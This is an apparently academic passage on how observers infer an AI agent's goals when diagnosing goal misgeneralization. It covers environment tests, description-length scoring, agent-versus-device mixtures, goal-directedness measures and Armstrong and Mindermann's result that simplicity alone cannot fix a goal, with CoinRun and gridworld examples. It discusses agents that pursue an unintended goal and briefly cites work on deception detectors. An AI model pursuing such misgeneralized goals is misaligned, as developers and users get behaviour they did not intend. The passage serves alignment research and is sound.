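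### Choosing the environments

If the researchers had only rotated and reflected the grids, they would have found one goal and no sign that the system sought keys. So an obvious objection to the invariance requirement is that the tester chooses the class of environments, and a different class may give a different answer.

The objection is only partly right. If the planner is held fixed, adding environments can eliminate goals but never bring one back. In the corridor, once the agent has ignored a coin that it knew about, no further test can restore the coin as its only goal. A tester who never lengthens the corridor will not learn whether the agent wants the far end or cell 7, but can still conclude that the agent failed in its goal, because both goals are wrong. Rejecting a goal is therefore safer than attributing one, since the next environment may always refute the attribution.

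A rejected goal can fit the evidence again if someone removes environments from the class. A defender of the coin reading might say that starting in cell 5 was unfair because the agent had always started in cell 1 and was confused. That exclusion would be reasonable if the agent moved back and forth at random, since the test would then show little about its goal. But confusion is a poor explanation if the agent went straight to the far end. Testers can guard against unjustified exclusions by deciding in advance which environments count and what would disqualify one.

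Amin and Singh offer a rule for choosing the next environment. The experimenter tracks the reward functions that still fit and picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most. They prove that, with only slightly more experiments, this rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy. However, the experimenter can only choose from the available class of environments, and what counts as eliminating "the most" depends on how the experimenter weights the possible reward functions. For example, an experimenter who gives almost no weight to reward functions that value keys will see little reason to put a key in the grid.

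For a deployed system, the natural class of environments is the range of situations it will meet in use. This choice is less arbitrary, but nobody can list all those situations, and the answer may no longer hold if people put the system to another use, as with the lamp that gets a switch.

### Goals that depend on context

The requirement is less strict than it may seem, because what the agent pursues can change as long as the reward function stays the same. A person who drinks coffee in the morning and refuses it at night still has a goal. If the state includes the time of day, a single reward function can value coffee in the morning and sleep at night.

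The requirement becomes empty if the observer goes so far as to include a label for the environment in the state. A single reward function can then assign reward for reaching the coin in corridor 1 and the far end in corridor 2. Since the agent cannot change the label, its behaviour in one corridor places no limit on what it might value in another. The observer must therefore infer the goal separately in each environment, with as much uncertainty as if that environment were the only one observed.

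An observer can often avoid supposing that a goal depends on context by allowing the agent to value several things at once. An agent that valued the goal square highly and keys slightly would usually ignore a key that required a detour, but would favour a path with a key when it was as short as the alternatives. This roughly matches what GPT-OSS-20B did and doesn't require its goal to have changed between grids. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward is easier to identify when it is restricted to a combination of a few chosen features, but the observer can then find only goals built from those features.

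Some behaviour seems to depend on context. Mini and colleagues' mouse, for example, went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. A rule based on distances predicted most of its choices. This rule is much better than a label for each maze because it applies to mazes the observer has not yet seen. But it could describe either what the mouse wants or when it notices the cheese. We cannot tell which from the invariance requirement, because both descriptions use one goal and one planner for every maze and differ in whether the goal or the planner is more complicated.

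## Scoring goal explanations by simplicity

When two accounts of the same behaviour differ only in whether the goal or the planner is more complicated, an observer applying the parsimony requirement chooses the account that is shorter as a whole. The observer therefore needs a way to measure the length of an explanation, and that length depends partly on what the observer already knows.

### Measuring length in bits

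Suppose one sequence of 10,000 binary digits repeats 0001 throughout, and another records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. A very short computer program can print the first sequence ("print 0001, 2,500 times"). The shortest program for the second is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself, because there is no pattern to exploit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses this contrast to introduce a general method for choosing between explanations. The best hypothesis *H* for some data *D* is the one with the smallest total

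*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data with its help. If the hypothesis gives the data probability *P*(*D* | *H*), the second term is −log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*).

For example, suppose an agent makes 20 moves, each in one of four directions. Encoding the moves without a goal takes 40 bits. If a proposed goal gives each of the agent's moves a probability of 0.9, encoding them takes only about 3 bits. Including the goal then shortens the explanation if stating it takes fewer than 37 bits.

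The second term is fixed once the hypothesis gives probabilities, but the first depends on the language in which the observer states the hypothesis. A theorem limits this dependence. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that a program in one general-purpose language can include a translator for another, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than a constant. The constant is negligible for a very long sequence, but it can easily exceed a ten-bit difference between two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Grünwald warns that the theorem guarantees little for small samples.

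The length also depends on what the reader has been given. The *conditional complexity* *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. The position of a coin, for instance, takes several bits to state, but almost none if the reader has a map of the level with the coin marked on it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use these ideas to decide whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newtonian physics predicts its path more easily. If we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would also have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola.

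Their method compares two weighted averages, called *mixtures*. Let *x* be the sequence of the system's observations and *y* the sequence of its actions. For each device *d*, let *d*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that its rule would produce those actions. The device mixture is

*M*_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over all the devices under consideration and *w*_d is the weight the observer gives each one in advance. In the general version of the method, *w*_d = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the device's description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

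The agent mixture has the same form:

*M*_g(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*).

Here *u* is a possible goal expressed as a reward function, *w*_u is its weight, and π_u(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take those actions. The agent usually takes one of the best available actions but sometimes makes a mistake. Since the observer does not know how often, the method averages over every error rate from 0 to 1.

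The observer starts by considering an agent and a device equally likely. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g(*y* | *x*) / [*M*_g(*y* | *x*) + *M*_d(*y* | *x*)].

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each had a weight of 1/4. A device was a rule that chose a move based only on the last move and what was in the next cell. This gave 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there were more than 100 trillion such rules. Goals had an advantage because there were only four, while the device mixture had to spread its probability over a huge range of rules. The experiments did not measure the length of each description.

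Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor, with one balloon farther ahead and the other three behind it. Only one of the four goals predicts these moves. Averaged over all error rates, that goal gives them a probability of 1/11, so the agent mixture gives them about 1/4 × 1/11 = 0.023. The device mixture gives them 0.0035, and the probability of an agent is 0.87. But the rule "if the way is clear, keep going" would produce the same ten moves. If there were 40 balloons, 39 of them behind the triangle, the probability of an agent would fall to 0.39 for the same moves.

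Orseau and colleagues report each result as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to the path. A lower score is better, and each additional point means that the path is about 2.7 times less probable under the mixture.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
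| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The third path shows that an agent does not have to be efficient. The last path shows that "device" is partly a leftover category. Assigning each move probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The path counts as a device because the device mixture scores slightly better than the other, not because anyone has found a rule that explains the path.

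In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent score of 92.14 was worse than the device score of 64.49, so the triangle looked like a device. When the researchers allowed the agent to switch goals, its score improved to 30.30 and the triangle looked like an agent. A system can therefore look like a device simply because the comparison leaves out the right kind of agent.

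Another difficulty with the general version of the method is that someone can turn any agent into a device by writing one program that contains both its goal and a general planning method. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planning method. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against such devices. They note that this could make everything look like an agent, and propose compensating by, for example, counting each bit of the goal twice. This may work well in practice, but the observer is then choosing how much weight to give a goal's length partly to get sensible verdicts.

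### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition on this method. They write τ for a *trajectory*, the path the agent takes, and define

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ *p*_agt(τ | *R*) · η_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ *p*_dev(τ | *d*) · η_dev(*d*).

The first sum runs over possible reward functions *R* and the second over possible devices *d*. The terms *p*_agt(τ | *R*) and *p*_dev(τ | *d*) are the probabilities of the path τ given a particular goal or device, and η_agt and η_dev are the weights. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths there, *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ). The observer can then infer the agent's probable goal, because the probability of each *R* is proportional to *p*_agt(τ | *R*) · η_agt(*R*).

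To check the definition, they scripted four types of path in a 20 × 20 grid, rather than using paths from trained policies. In the first type, the system takes a shortest path to a goal that is where it was in training. In the second, the goal has moved, but the system still takes a shortest path to the old location. The third represents a system that memorised one route and now starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it comes across the old route, it follows it to the goal. In the fourth, the system takes a shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

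| Type of path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores are again negative logarithms, so lower means more probable. The misgeneralizing path scores 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, which makes it far more probable as the work of an agent. The capability failure scores 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it counts as a device. These scores are rounded, since a gap of exactly 3 would give an agent probability of 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.047, while the reported 0.0674 implies a gap of about 2.63.

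The result is correct, but the test was easy because the method mainly had to distinguish shortest paths from random wandering. Guessing 50 moves at random would score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost the same as the device score for the capability failure. The comparison was also somewhat unequal because the agents in the mixture could use their row and column, while the devices could use only the kind of cell in front of them. The devices did not include a rule such as "in this cell, go left; in that one, go up", which could lead to the old goal from anywhere in the grid.

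Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose useful weights for the possible goals and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. They computed the mixtures only for this grid, so they have no score for the CoinRun agent.

### The missing false belief

In the grid, every possible goal was to reach a single square. One of these was to reach the goal square, whose location could change from path to path. An agent with that goal automatically knew where the goal square was and how the grid was laid out. The mixture therefore included no agent that wanted to reach the goal square but was wrong about its location.

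Such an agent would go straight to the old location, following the same path as the misgeneralizing agent. It would therefore also score 14.1 against 30 and count as a case of goal misgeneralization. This version of the method cannot show whether an agent has a wrong goal or a wrong belief, although the method can show whether an agent has a goal at all.

This is a limitation of the experiments more than of the general approach. The framework of Orseau and colleagues allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment and learn about it, although their tests also used a known map. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) makes false beliefs the main explanation. It suggests that a person whose actions look poor may be acting almost optimally according to a mistaken idea of what those actions do. The paper's method estimates this idea from the person's behaviour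 and uses it to infer what the person wants.

An observer can also infer goals and beliefs together. In a simplified form, the calculation is

*P*(*g*, *b* | actions) ∝ *P*(*g*) · *P*(*b*) · *P*(actions | *g*, *b*),

where *g* is a goal, *b* is a belief and ∝ means "is proportional to". *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a fuller version, in which beliefs change over time, and then assumes that the agent knows the true state of its environment. Beliefs then drop out of the calculation, as they did in the grid.

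*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) includes the agent's beliefs in the calculation. It represents a belief by dividing a fixed number of equal portions of probability among the possible states of the world. If a key could be in any of four boxes and there are three portions, there are 20 possible beliefs, and with four possible goals there are 80 pairs of belief and goal. The calculation is manageable in a small example like this, but the observer must also assign each belief a prior probability.

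### Adding the cost of beliefs

The parsimony requirement would set that probability by the length of the belief's description. Two explanations of the CoinRun agent can predict exactly the same moves. In one, it wants to reach the end of the level and all its beliefs are true. In the other, it wants the coin but falsely believes that the coin is at the end. The bit counts here are invented to show how the calculation works.

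One observer takes the test level as given. Naming either goal requires 4 bits, as it would if there were 16 equally likely goals. Describing true beliefs requires no bits, because the observer can read them off the level. Describing the false belief requires 10 bits, because the observer has to specify how the agent's picture of the level differs from the real one.

A second observer also treats the training reward and training history as given. Naming "coin" as the goal now takes no bits, because the reward already specified it. The false belief takes only 2 bits, because the observer can describe it as "things are as they were in training". Naming the end of the level still takes 4 bits.

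| Explanation | Test level given | Reward and training history also given |
|---|---|---|
| End, true beliefs | 4 | 4 |
| Coin, false belief | 4 + 10 = 14 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

For the first observer, wanting to reach the end takes 10 fewer bits to describe than wanting the coin, which makes it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more probable. For the second, wanting the coin takes 2 fewer bits and is therefore four times more probable. The first observer would report a goal failure and the second a capability failure, even though they agree about everything the agent did.

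More observations of the same kind would not narrow the gap between the two totals, because each new move adds the same number of bits to both. Orseau and colleagues note that the influence of the initial weights quickly fades as evidence accumulates, but this requires the explanations to predict different things. Only a test on which the explanations disagree, or separate evidence about what the agent believes, could change the gap. If the observer could reliably decode the agent's beliefs, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* attempts to do, they would no longer have to assume a belief because its description is short.

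The second observer used more information but is not necessarily right, because the scores in the second column could be different. Someone who knows the training history could describe the end of the level as "the place where training levels finished", which might also take 2 bits and would produce a tie. The belief scored at 2 bits may also need more, because it leaves out a further assumption about perception that the coin reading requires. Either objection could change the ranking without any new evidence about the agent's behaviour.

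The problem would be worse if the observer could choose any planner, because the shortest planner-reward pair might then be a degenerate one, such as a pair whose planner doesn't use the reward.

### Simplicity in states and in networks

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead treats a reward function as simple if it is *sparse*, meaning that it gives reward in only a few states or for only a few transitions between them. Xu and Rivera score a policy by how much more likely it is to arise from acting well on a random sparse reward function than from choosing actions at random. Since this is hard to calculate directly, they generate policies in both ways and train a program to tell the two groups apart.

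Counting rewarded states avoids the choice of a programming language, but it does not settle the dispute over the coin. Suppose a state in the seven-cell corridor consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell, which gives 49 states. "Reach the coin" rewards the seven states in which the two cells are the same. "Reach the far end" also rewards seven, one for each place the coin could be while the agent is in cell 7, so the two goals are equally sparse.

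The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* treats a goal as simpler if it needs fewer of the network's parameters. It suggests that training will tend to find such goals, since they leave more ways to set the remaining parameters. It predicts that "go to the end of the level" needs fewer neurons than "pick up the coin and go to the end". That seems plausible, but the first goal is part of the second, so it would be surprising if it were not simpler. Comparing the first goal with "get the coin" would be more useful, because the answer depends on how hard it is for the network to recognise coins and the ends of levels. The post presents its argument as a guess and reports no experiments. A commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

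This kind of simplicity could provide evidence about the agent. If experiments showed that networks of this type nearly always learn location before appearance, we would have reason to expect the CoinRun agent to seek the end of the level. A short description in an observer's preferred language is such evidence only if the language reflects what training tends to produce.

### Measuring how well a named goal predicts behaviour

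*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a specified goal than by guessing at random. The measure does not assign each goal a complexity penalty.

The goal is a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome. To turn it into predictions, they consider each average utility that the system could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how successful it is. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action *a* is proportional to

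exp(β · *E*[*U* | *a*]),

where *E*[*U* | *a*] is the average utility that follows from the action and β measures how strongly the system favours better actions. The observer chooses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities minus the logarithm that random guessing would give.

In their example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction gives the two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is

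(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure depends only on whether the goal is useful for predicting behaviour.

The score depends on the utility function that the observer names. If the observer has only a range of possible functions, the measure uses whichever best predicts the system's behaviour. If the range includes functions that reward the system's own actions, any policy that never acts at random can get the maximum score, because some function will reward exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting the observer consider only the effects of actions. They mention penalising complex utility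 functions as an alternative.

Even with this restriction, the best-scoring goal may not be the one the system was optimising. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region of a grid that earned the main reward and scored optimal policies for that reward. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best function in a broad class stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest rewarded squares and so behaved as if only those squares were rewarded.

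In the dispute over the coin, an observer could score the agent's behaviour against two goals, "get the coin" and "reach the end". The scores would be the same in training levels, but "reach the end" would presumably score much higher in levels where the coin has been moved. However, the measure is based on the average utility of the actions' actual outcomes, so an agent that wanted the coin but was wrong about its location would get a low score for "get the coin", even though that was its goal.

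Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise two further problems in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The first is that if there is no cheese in the grid, nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so its score for wanting cheese is 0. No behaviour could score higher, so this does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The second is how finely the observer should specify a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. Both problems arise if the CoinRun agent wants only coins beside the end wall. This goal fits the training levels perfectly, but once someone moves the coin, no action can achieve it, and the agent would score 0 whatever it did.

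## Why simplicity alone does not fix the goal

A planner can contain more than a false belief about the coin. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) let the observer propose any planner and ask whether preferring short descriptions is then enough to find the agent's goal. They wrote about people, whose biases nobody can list in advance. Observers of AI systems are in a similar position because they are often uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of the systems they study, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes.

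### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations it has never met. Further tests of its behaviour therefore can't help. The observer only has to split the policy π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R* for which

*p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function. For example, one can say that a player who loses every game of chess wants to win but has a planner that turns every goal into the same bad moves.

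Adding environments helped Amin and Singh only because they held the planner fixed. Here the planner can account for anything the agent does.

Acting on the wrong reward function can lead to bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does on the agent's behalf, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which the helper falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

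Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method of inference works without assumptions. The usual remedy is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely. The paper's main claim is that this remedy fails here.

### Three degenerate pairs

The claim rests on three degenerate pairs that fit every policy. One uses a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later consequences, and another uses an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

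- A planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other.
- An anti-greedy planner, with a reward of −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other.

Each pair reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly but explains none of it, because it contains the policy ready-made.

The pairs are also short. *K* is again the length of the shortest program, in bits. The instruction "apply the planner to the reward" turns any pair that fits into the policy. If that instruction takes *a* bits, then

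*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*.

Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance "give 1 for doing what this policy does, and take the action with the highest reward". If that takes *b* bits, then

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *b* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

This is true for every pair that fits, including the shortest, so each degenerate pair is at most *a* + *b* bits longer than the shortest pair.

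Reversing a goal also adds little to the length of a description. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, one can change the sign of the reward and have the planner change it back before planning. The behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only two negations, but the new pair attributes the opposite goal, so length hardly distinguishes the two pairs. For example, someone who always takes the best-paid job might want money and choose well, or want to be poor and always choose as badly as possible.

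### What is proved and what is conjectured

This proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that they are shorter than a pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *reasonable* pair. Suppose *a* + *b* is 10 bits. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, it could be up to 1,024 times as probable as each degenerate pair, and choosing the simplest pair would identify the right goal.

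The paper therefore conjectures that, for a human policy, the reasonable pair is well above the minimum length. The support is mostly qualitative. One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include the strength of this bias in every situation and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The biases in the degenerate pairs are trivial by comparison. Two of these pairs describe an agent that never makes a mistake, and the third describes one that makes the same mistake at every step.

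A second argument is that judgements of rationality vary. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore seems to require information that is not in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

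These arguments make it likely that the reasonable pair is long, but they would need to show that it is longer than the policy. The policy is also long, because people's behaviour is complicated. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might already combine their goals and biases, so that stating them separately would add almost no length. The variation in human judgement is better evidence, but one of the competing judgements could still correspond to the shortest pair.

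The conjecture is probably false for some machines, such as a program that plays chess by searching for moves that lead to a win. The shortest description of its policy probably consists of the rules of chess, the search method and the goal of winning. The greedy pair has to include all three to specify which moves earn the reward, so it is slightly longer than the natural account. It is unclear whether a trained network is more like this program or more like a person.

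Simplicity has served physics well, although the argument about lengths may seem to count against it there too. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and these also have degenerate combinations, such as empty initial conditions with a law that lists everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post about the theorem, answers that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it does not matter in practice which one we use. With goals it does matter because, as *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains, we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better.

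This answer is only partly convincing, because physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and a law that lists actual events is useless for that. But it identifies a weakness in the case for simplicity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says its author knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The paper quotes a recent defence of simplicity from statistical learning theory that does not assume the truth is simple. Such a defence concerns how well a method learns to predict, so it gives no reason to prefer one of two pairs that make the same predictions.

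### An agent that always moves right

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss goal misgeneralization, so the following application is not theirs. For an idealised CoinRun agent that moves right in every situation, the three degenerate pairs are the first three rows of this table. The fourth row comes from their first theorem, which allows an observer to attach any goal to a planner that ignores that goal.

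| Planner | Reward | Account of the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for moving right | Wants to move right, and does | Goal failure |
| Always returns "move right" | 0 for everything | Wants nothing | No goal to get wrong |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for moving right | Wants not to move right, and always makes the worst choice | Wrong goal, pursued incompetently |
| Always returns "move right" | 1 for getting the coin | Wants the coin, but its planning ignores what it wants | Capability failure |

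For a human policy, the greedy pair is absurd because its reward function is an enormous list of everything the person does. In CoinRun, that list shrinks to "1 for moving right", and the pair is the rightward reading. The pair with a reward of 0 and a planner that ignores it is the reflex reading. Researchers take both of these degenerate pairs seriously as accounts of the agent, and the two lead to different verdicts.

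All four rows predict the same action everywhere, so no behaviour in any level could separate them. Swapping the controls would not help either, because the reward is for the action itself and not for ending up farther right.

The rows do differ in what they imply about other goals. A greedy planner with a reward for moving left would move left, but the planner in the second and fourth rows would still move right. Testing this would require changing the agent's reward without changing its planner, and so knowing which part of the agent, if any, is the reward.

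### The choice of language

The four accounts are all so short that their ranking by length depends on the language the observer writes them in. A built-in instruction for "take the action with the highest reward" shortens the greedy pair, while one for "always do this" shortens the reflex. Lengths in two languages can differ by up to a constant, and a constant of only about five bits would be enough to reverse the ranking of these accounts.

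The problem is less serious for people if the conjecture is right, because the reasonable pair would then be longer by all the bits needed to describe human biases. A small change of language would not close that gap, but a large one could. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes an extremely long program.

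They exclude such languages by limiting their results to "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, reversing a sign and choosing the highest value. They leave it to intuition how brief is brief enough, and note that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann have good reason to exclude languages that give the reasonable pair a special short code. Such a language already contains information about which pairs are reasonable, so an observer who chose it would be supplying the answer through the language. They think observers should add this information openly, as *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must already share many of them, since they often agree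 about what other people want.

### Assuming that the agent is competent

A natural normative assumption is that agents are good at getting what they want. This excludes the anti-greedy planner and, if planners must do well for many different rewards, a planner that ignores its reward. But it does not exclude the reward in the greedy pair. An agent rewarded for doing whatever it does always receives the highest possible reward, so a perfectly rational planner with that reward would produce the same behaviour.

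If an observer assumes that the agent that always moves right is competent, they will conclude that it failed in its goal. Assuming competence will often favour this conclusion, because it limits the mistakes that an observer can blame on false beliefs or missing skills.

Vanessa Kosoy's method, which Xu and Rivera summarise, handles the greedy pair differently. Roughly, it looks for a goal that is much simpler than the agent's policy and than any policy that achieves the goal better. "Win at chess" does well on this test because it is much shorter than any policy that wins as often. A reward for doing whatever the agent does fails because it is about as complex as the policy. The method would identify no clear goal in an agent whose policy is "Always move right", because that policy is too short for any goal to be much simpler. This result favours the reflex reading, whereas assuming the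 agent is competent favours the rightward reading.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much the assumption of competence contributes. They simulated twelve kinds of agent, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it and the rewards together to match the agents' behaviour. They then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

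Training the network first to imitate a perfectly rational agent gave an average result of 86.4%. Without that step, the reported result was 2.6% for every kind of agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about what the agents wanted.

Yet the version without the first step predicted behaviour better. The researchers moved the walls and computed what a perfectly rational agent would do next under each version. The version that had failed to find the rewards predicted 72.4% of the moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that had found them. The researchers did not choose explanations by their length, so the experiment does not test the conjecture. But it shows that the problem arises in practice, since the explanation that predicted better had the wrong goals.

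### Measuring simplicity differently

Another reply is to count computing time as well as length. This penalizes the greedy planner, which has to check every possible action against the policy to see which one earns the reward. But the penalty is small under one standard measure, which adds only the logarithm of running time to the total, so checking four actions instead of one adds about 2 bits.

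Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to avoid most of this extra computation under stricter measures. If the planner has access to the code that computes the reward, it can detect that the code merely contains the policy, and run the policy directly. The planner that ignores its reward does not need this trick, because it takes no longer to run than the policy.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward would not help, since in each degenerate pair one of the two is already about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could still divide the possible situations into two groups and use the greedy pair in one and the planner that ignores its reward in the other. This spreads the complexity between planner and reward without improving the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann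 also regard the equal-complexity requirement as ad hoc, and they are right that nothing about goals suggests it.

### Learning how the agent plans

If observers know what an agent wants in some tasks, they can use those tasks to learn how it plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also tried this. They trained their network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the available reward. The figure for the same network was 67.0% when they instead trained it on the assumption that agents are perfectly rational, and 79.7% when they assumed that agents usually choose better actions but sometimes make random mistakes.

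For perfectly rational agents, the network that had learned from known rewards did worse than an exact planning method, collecting 86.9% compared with 98.1%. The researchers conclude that, at least with the networks available in 2019, the losses from approximate planning outweighed the gains from learning the biases.

The method also assumes that the agent plans the same way in different tasks, which the paper calls a very strong assumption. That is especially doubtful for an agent that has just failed in a new situation, because on the capability reading its planning works in training and breaks down elsewhere.

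Developers know which reward they used to train an AI system, but not whether the system pursues it. Suppose an observer assumes that the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the coin and studies how it plans in the training levels. The coin is always at the far right in those levels, so a planner that always heads there fits the agent's behavior perfectly, and so does one that locates the coin and goes to it. The observer cannot tell which planner the agent uses, even after assuming the intended goal.

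When the observer does know the planner, irrational behaviour need not be an obstacle to inferring preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a rational agent that keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards are worth, and so reveals nothing about its preferences. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one it values more.

Even knowing the planner is not always enough. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose preferences can reverse like this as time passes. It shows that behaviour generally does not reveal enough about such an agent's reward to work out which policy would be best for it.

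A more recent approach is to assume that a bias takes a particular form and then design a test for it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success. Suppose the user notices only half of all successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed 30% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like someone who notices every success of an option that succeeds 30% of the time. If the observer sees only the choices and does not know the true success rates, no method can tell these two users apart better than guessing.

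Confirmation bias is different, at least in their model, where a user who is confident in an option tends to perceive its failures as successes. The observer can test for this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. A user with accurate perception will abandon it, but a confident user with the bias will probably keep choosing it. This test does not help identify the user who overlooks successes, because that user perceives failures correctly.

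The test for confirmation bias works because the observer compares two specified planners that predict different behaviour. It is therefore an intervention test plus the normative assumption that users either perceive results accurately or have this particular bias. An observer who allowed any planner could always find one that fitted the result.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem applies to policies, so evidence about how an agent produces its behaviour could in principle get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, so they compare hands and the better one wins the money.

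A card player might want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want her opponent Bob to win because she is trying to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but because each comes with a different belief, both lead to the same decision.

If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first version's goal is to make money and the second's is for Bob to win, even though both act the same way in this hand.

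Armstrong and Mindermann then point out that this inference assumes the variables mean what their names suggest. A programmer can name any number "chance of winning", and the components of a trained network have no names. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical account of treating systems as agents, likewise accepts that one system can generally be an agent in many different ways.

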